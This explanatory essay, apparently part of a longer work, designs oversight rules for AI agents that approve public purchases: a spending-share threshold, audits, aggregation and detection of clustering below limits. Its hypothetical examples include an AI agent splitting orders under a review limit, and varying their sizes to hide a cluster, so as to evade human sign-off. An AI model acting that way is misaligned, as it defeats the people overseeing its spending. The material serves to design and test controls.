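Perry's figures suggest that a specialist can make about 378 awards a year by hand. Suppose the invented agency's AI agents make 40,000 approvals a year when they control 12.5 per cent of spending. The agency would then need about 106 more specialists to take all the work back. At 50 per cent, with four times as many approvals, it would need more than 420. The agency concludes that it could never recruit that many, so it treats 50 per cent as the danger level.

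A response takes 18 months: three to confirm that the share has crossed the line, three to get money for new posts, and twelve to recruit and train buyers. Hospitals still need medicines in the meantime, so the agents' share keeps growing. It doubles twice in 18 months, so the response-time formula puts the line at a quarter of 50 per cent, or 12.5 per cent. The share will grow from 2 per cent to that line in about two years.

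| Part | The agency's rule |
|---|---|
| Quantity | Share of the past year's spending that AI agents approved and no person examined |
| Level | 12.5 per cent |
| Detector | The national audit office, which checks payment records and review logs every month |
| Response | The agents get no new types of purchase and no higher limits, and the agency has new buyers at work within 18 months |
| Who may change it | The audit office may lower the line at once, but raising it takes a two-thirds vote of the legislature after six months' notice |

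This line has no safety margin. It would have to be at 6.25 per cent if the share began doubling every six months, or if staff cuts halved the share of spending that people could take back.

Staff cuts create pressure to delegate more. In October 2026 Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager at the US Agriculture Department, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because the department no longer had the resources (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). He would let AI agents do the work and report back, though with minimal privileges and continuous monitoring. At the same event, an adviser at the US border agency wanted to keep people in the loop.

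### Why the detector cannot count signatures

An earlier DLA system, PACE, awarded 333,304 contracts worth more than $1.5 billion in fiscal years 2008 to 2010 without any human involvement. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Controls Governing the Procurement Automated Contract Evaluation System Need Improvement* (2012) explains that the software added a contracting officer's electronic signature to every contract without notifying the officer before or afterwards. Counting unsigned contracts would therefore not have revealed that no human was involved.

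The Inspector General concluded that this broke the law, because people cannot intend to sign a document they have never seen. DLA replied that the law allows electronic agents, and that officers show the necessary intent when they know how the system works and let it use their signatures. Even if this settles who is legally bound by a contract, the contract may have been signed without anyone looking at it.

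The audit office in the example therefore counts a purchase as examined only if the logs show that a named person opened the file before approving it. That person must also have passed a planted-error test.

### One purchase split into five

Suppose an AI agent has to buy $1.2 million of hospital beds. To avoid waiting for human sign-off, it places five orders of $240,000 with the same supplier, each below the $250,000 limit.

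An aggregation rule can catch this by adding up everything the agents have ordered from a supplier over the latest twelve months. A person must examine any order that takes the total above $250,000. The second order brings it to $480,000, so the payment system holds that order and shows the reviewer both. Only the first order, for $240,000, has gone through unexamined. The rule should not use calendar years, because the agent could then avoid review by placing one order in December and another in January.

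The rule also stops some innocent orders. A supplier that sells the agency $25,000 of food a month will pass the limit in the eleventh month. If the total resets to zero after each review, that supplier needs about one review a year. Even if the agents approve $1 billion a year, which is 12.5 per cent of the agency's spending, the rule can trigger no more than 4,000 reviews, a tenth of the number of approvals.

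Auditors have used similar matching on US government purchase cards. They looked for transactions that shared details such as the date, merchant and card number, and identified about 226,000 potential split purchases worth more than $560 million, FEDweek reports. A separate audit of the Department of Veterans Affairs found that a cardholder had bought 16 hospital bed cables for about $2,900 and then another 16 from the same vendor 22 minutes later, according to FEDweek.

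Matching by supplier name fails if one owner controls several suppliers. Palguta and Pertold (2017), in *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts*, studied a Czech reform that let public bodies choose who could bid for contracts below new thresholds. Contracts clustered just below those thresholds, and the manipulated ones were about three times as likely to go to firms with hidden owners. The agency should add up orders by owner and require a person to examine any purchase from a firm that will not name its owners.

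### What a 1 per cent audit finds

The aggregation rule still misses a purchase that an agent splits among unrelated suppliers. The audit office therefore also examines a random 1 per cent of the agents' 40,000 approvals, or 400 a year. If 0.5 per cent of all approvals are pieces of split purchases, the chance that the sample contains at least one is:

1 − 0.995^400 ≈ 86.5 per cent

The auditor also has to recognise the piece. An order for $240,000 of beds looks normal until someone checks the orders around it. If auditors recognise only half of the pieces they see, the chance of finding one falls to 63 per cent.

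An audit that finds splitting will still miss most of it. In this example, 0.5 per cent of approvals is 200 orders, which could come from forty purchases of $1.2 million, each split into five orders. Even if every piece in the sample led the auditor to the other four, the audit would uncover only about two of the forty purchases. If the sample contained no split orders, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.75 per cent, or 300 orders.

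The office would do better to give every dollar the same chance of selection. The forty purchases account for 0.5 per cent of approvals but 4.8 per cent of the $1 billion, so 400 selections made this way would pick one of them about 19 times.

But the auditors must sample the AI agents' approvals separately. One DLA centre chose awards for review mainly by their dollar value, and its September 2010 review included no PACE awards. At another centre, the Department of Defense Inspector General found that only 27 of 671 reviewed awards came from PACE.

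### Raising the line by a quarter each year

Suppose the legislature raises the line by a quarter every year because each increase seems modest. After five years the line has risen from 12.5 per cent to about 38 per cent. If the share still doubles every nine months, it will grow from 38 to 50 per cent in three and a half months, but the response takes 18 months.

At that rate of growth, the rule would fail well before the fifth increase. Two increases would bring the line to 19.5 per cent by the end of the second year. The share would cross it about six months later, leaving only 12 months to respond.

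Buyers can quickly make use of a higher limit. *Discretion at the Margin* (Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño, 2026) studied public purchasing in Colombia and Chile. In December 2024, Chile raised the ceiling on a quick form of direct purchase from 30 to 100 tax units (roughly $2,100 to $7,000). The number of formal tenders between those values fell from 4,775 to 837 a month.

Buyers also rush to act before a rule tightens. Colombia bans most direct contracting for about four months before a presidential election. In the last two weeks before the ban, public bodies sign about three times as many direct contracts as in other years. To prevent such a rush, the audit office can lower the threshold without notice.

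### Signs that the rule is failing

An outsider can judge the agency's rule by five signs.

| Sign | How to compute it | Innocent explanation to exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases cluster below the limit | Count purchases up to 5 per cent below $250,000 and up to 5 per cent above, and compare each count with what the rest of the data predict | Buyers and sellers like round numbers |
| Waivers are common | Divide the spending that waivers exempted by all the spending that the rule would have sent to a person | There was an emergency |
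| Reviews change nothing | Divide the number of decisions that reviewers changed by the number they reviewed | The agents rarely make mistakes |
| Approvals are too quick | Take the median time between opening a file and approving it | The orders are simple, or reviewers have better tools |
| Amendments loosen the rule | List every change as looser or tighter, and add up how far the level has moved | Prices have risen, or new evidence supports a looser rule |

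Public contract records and the text of the rule are enough to check for clustering and amendments. Checking for the other three signs requires the agency's logs, so the rule has to make the agency publish them.

### Testing for clustering

Suppose the agency made 300 purchases between $237,500 and $250,000 but only 60 between $250,000 and $262,500. That looks suspicious, but small purchases are usually more common than large ones, and $250,000 is a round number.

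A test in *Simple Local Polynomial Density Estimators* (2018) deals with the first problem. It makes two estimates of how densely purchases are packed at the limit, one using only purchases below it and the other using only those above. Without manipulation, the two should be about the same. The test needs many purchases, because manipulation leaves little data on the side that people avoid, which makes the estimate there less certain. *Kernel Choice Matters for Local Polynomial Density Estimators at Boundaries* (2023) discusses this difficulty.

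Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño's method also estimates how many purchases are out of place. They divide each purchase's estimated value by the limit that applied to it, and group the results into bins 1 per cent wide. They then fit a smooth curve to the bins, leaving out those from 5 per cent below the limit to 4 per cent above. The curve shows how many purchases to expect in the bins they left out. If it predicts 100 purchases just below the invented agency's limit and there are 300, the excess is 200.

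In Colombia, researchers found 49,631 more purchases than expected just below the limit for the simplest procedure. These excess purchases made up 86 per cent of all purchases priced within 5 per cent below the limit. Round numbers cannot explain most of the excess, because the cluster moved each January when the limit changed with the minimum wage, much as the merger cluster moved with its threshold. Consulting contracts, which are exempt from a second, higher limit, showed no cluster below that limit. Some other exempt purchases showed small clusters, perhaps because officials find the limit a convenient figure for a budget.

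In the United States, *Rules Versus Discretion in Public Procurement* (Carril, 2019) similarly found a spike in federal contracts just below $100,000, the limit for simplified purchasing. After the government raised the limit to $150,000, the spike moved to just below the new limit. Records from before a limit existed are also a useful comparison. *Recurrent losers* (2026) reports that in the Philippines, only 2 to 20 contested contracts a year were worth up to 5 per cent less than 150 million pesos before that figure became an approval ceiling. It also cautions that some clusters are unrelated to a ceiling.

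Splitting does not seem to cause most of these clusters. Carril found almost the same spike among offices that had bought from a firm only once that year. In Colombia, purchases just below the lower limit were only slightly more likely than others to have a similar purchase from the same supplier within 45 days. Officials there may instead set a low initial value and add to the contract later, since the law lets them increase it by up to half. About 46 per cent of the contracts that officials had kept just below the higher limit ended up above it. The invented agency's aggregation rule should therefore count additions to existing contracts as well as new orders.

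An AI agent could also split a $1.2 million purchase into six orders of different sizes, between $150,000 and $245,000, without creating a visible cluster. The aggregation rule would still catch the orders if they went to one supplier.

A cluster of contracts just below a limit shows that buyers respond to the limit, but it doesn't prove harm. In Colombia, contracts just below the higher limit attracted about half as many bidders as those just above it, and buyers got smaller discounts. But VoxEU describes Italian research on whether avoiding very strict rules might sometimes improve purchasing. GAO's *Government Purchase Cards* found little evidence of improper small purchases by US agencies, although the agencies' records were often incomplete.

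### Waivers, reviews and time

The Defense Logistics Agency keeps a record that could serve as a model for a waiver log. Its *13.003 Policy* requires officials to record a reason whenever they exclude an individual purchase or material from automation, and to report these exclusions every month. Automation is the default for most items, so officials must justify keeping a person involved. The invented agency should instead record a reason whenever it exempts a purchase from human examination.

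The log should measure waivers by the spending they cover, because a single waiver can apply to many awards. In 2011, DLA guidance waived contracting officers' duty to have personal knowledge of each fully automated award. At the rate of the preceding years, that waiver would have covered about 111,000 awards a year. If an agency attributes its waivers to an emergency, an outsider can check whether they covered goods the emergency required and ended when it did.

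Planted errors can show whether reviewers who change few decisions are careless. It also helps to check what happens after a reviewer finds a problem. At one DLA centre, ten reports on PACE prices recommended no corrective action, although one listed a group of awards that had cost 80 per cent more than comparable purchases. The comparisons ignored quantities, so the overcharging may not have been real, but the reviewers neither corrected the prices nor fixed their method.

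Review times are only comparable between similar purchases. Suppose the median time for equipment orders above $250,000 falls from 90 minutes to five. Better software might explain this if reviewers still catch as many planted errors as before. If they catch fewer, they have probably stopped reading the files. The median is more useful than the average here, because a few very long reviews can keep the average high even when hundreds of others are short.

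### When a higher limit is justified

Inflation is a good reason to raise a limit set in dollars. US law requires most purchasing thresholds to be adjusted for consumer prices every five years, as the Department of Energy's *Federal Acquisition Circular 2025-06 Summary of Rule* (2025) explains. An outsider can check whether inflation accounts for an increase by comparing the limit with prices over a long period.

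The simplified purchasing limit rose from $100,000 in 1994 to $350,000 in October 2025. The limit for the smallest purchases, which need no competing bids, started at $2,500 (Congressional Research Service, *Misuse of Government Purchase Cards*) and rose to $15,000 in October 2025 (Department of Energy, 2025). Consumer prices slightly more than doubled over that time, so inflation accounts for about half of the increase in the simplified purchasing limit and about a quarter of the increase in the limit for the smallest purchases.

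The rest was a deliberate loosening, though there were respectable reasons for it. Carril estimates that stricter procedures cost an average of $12,800 per contract, and that officials who share their agency's aims make more than 82 per cent of purchases. Contracts under the stricter rules also had more problems later, such as delays and cost overruns. Carril puts the best limit at $345,000. That figure depends on how many officials can be trusted, and nobody has a comparable estimate for AI agents, so it does not justify giving AI agents the same limit.

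Inflation is no reason to raise the 12.5 per cent line, because rising prices affect both the agents' spending and total spending. A higher line is justified only if people could take back more of the work, the share is growing more slowly, or the agency can respond faster. An outsider can use the formula to check whether a higher line is justified. For example, if the agency sets money aside now for the new posts, its response time falls from 18 months to 15, and the line can safely rise to about 15.7 per cent.
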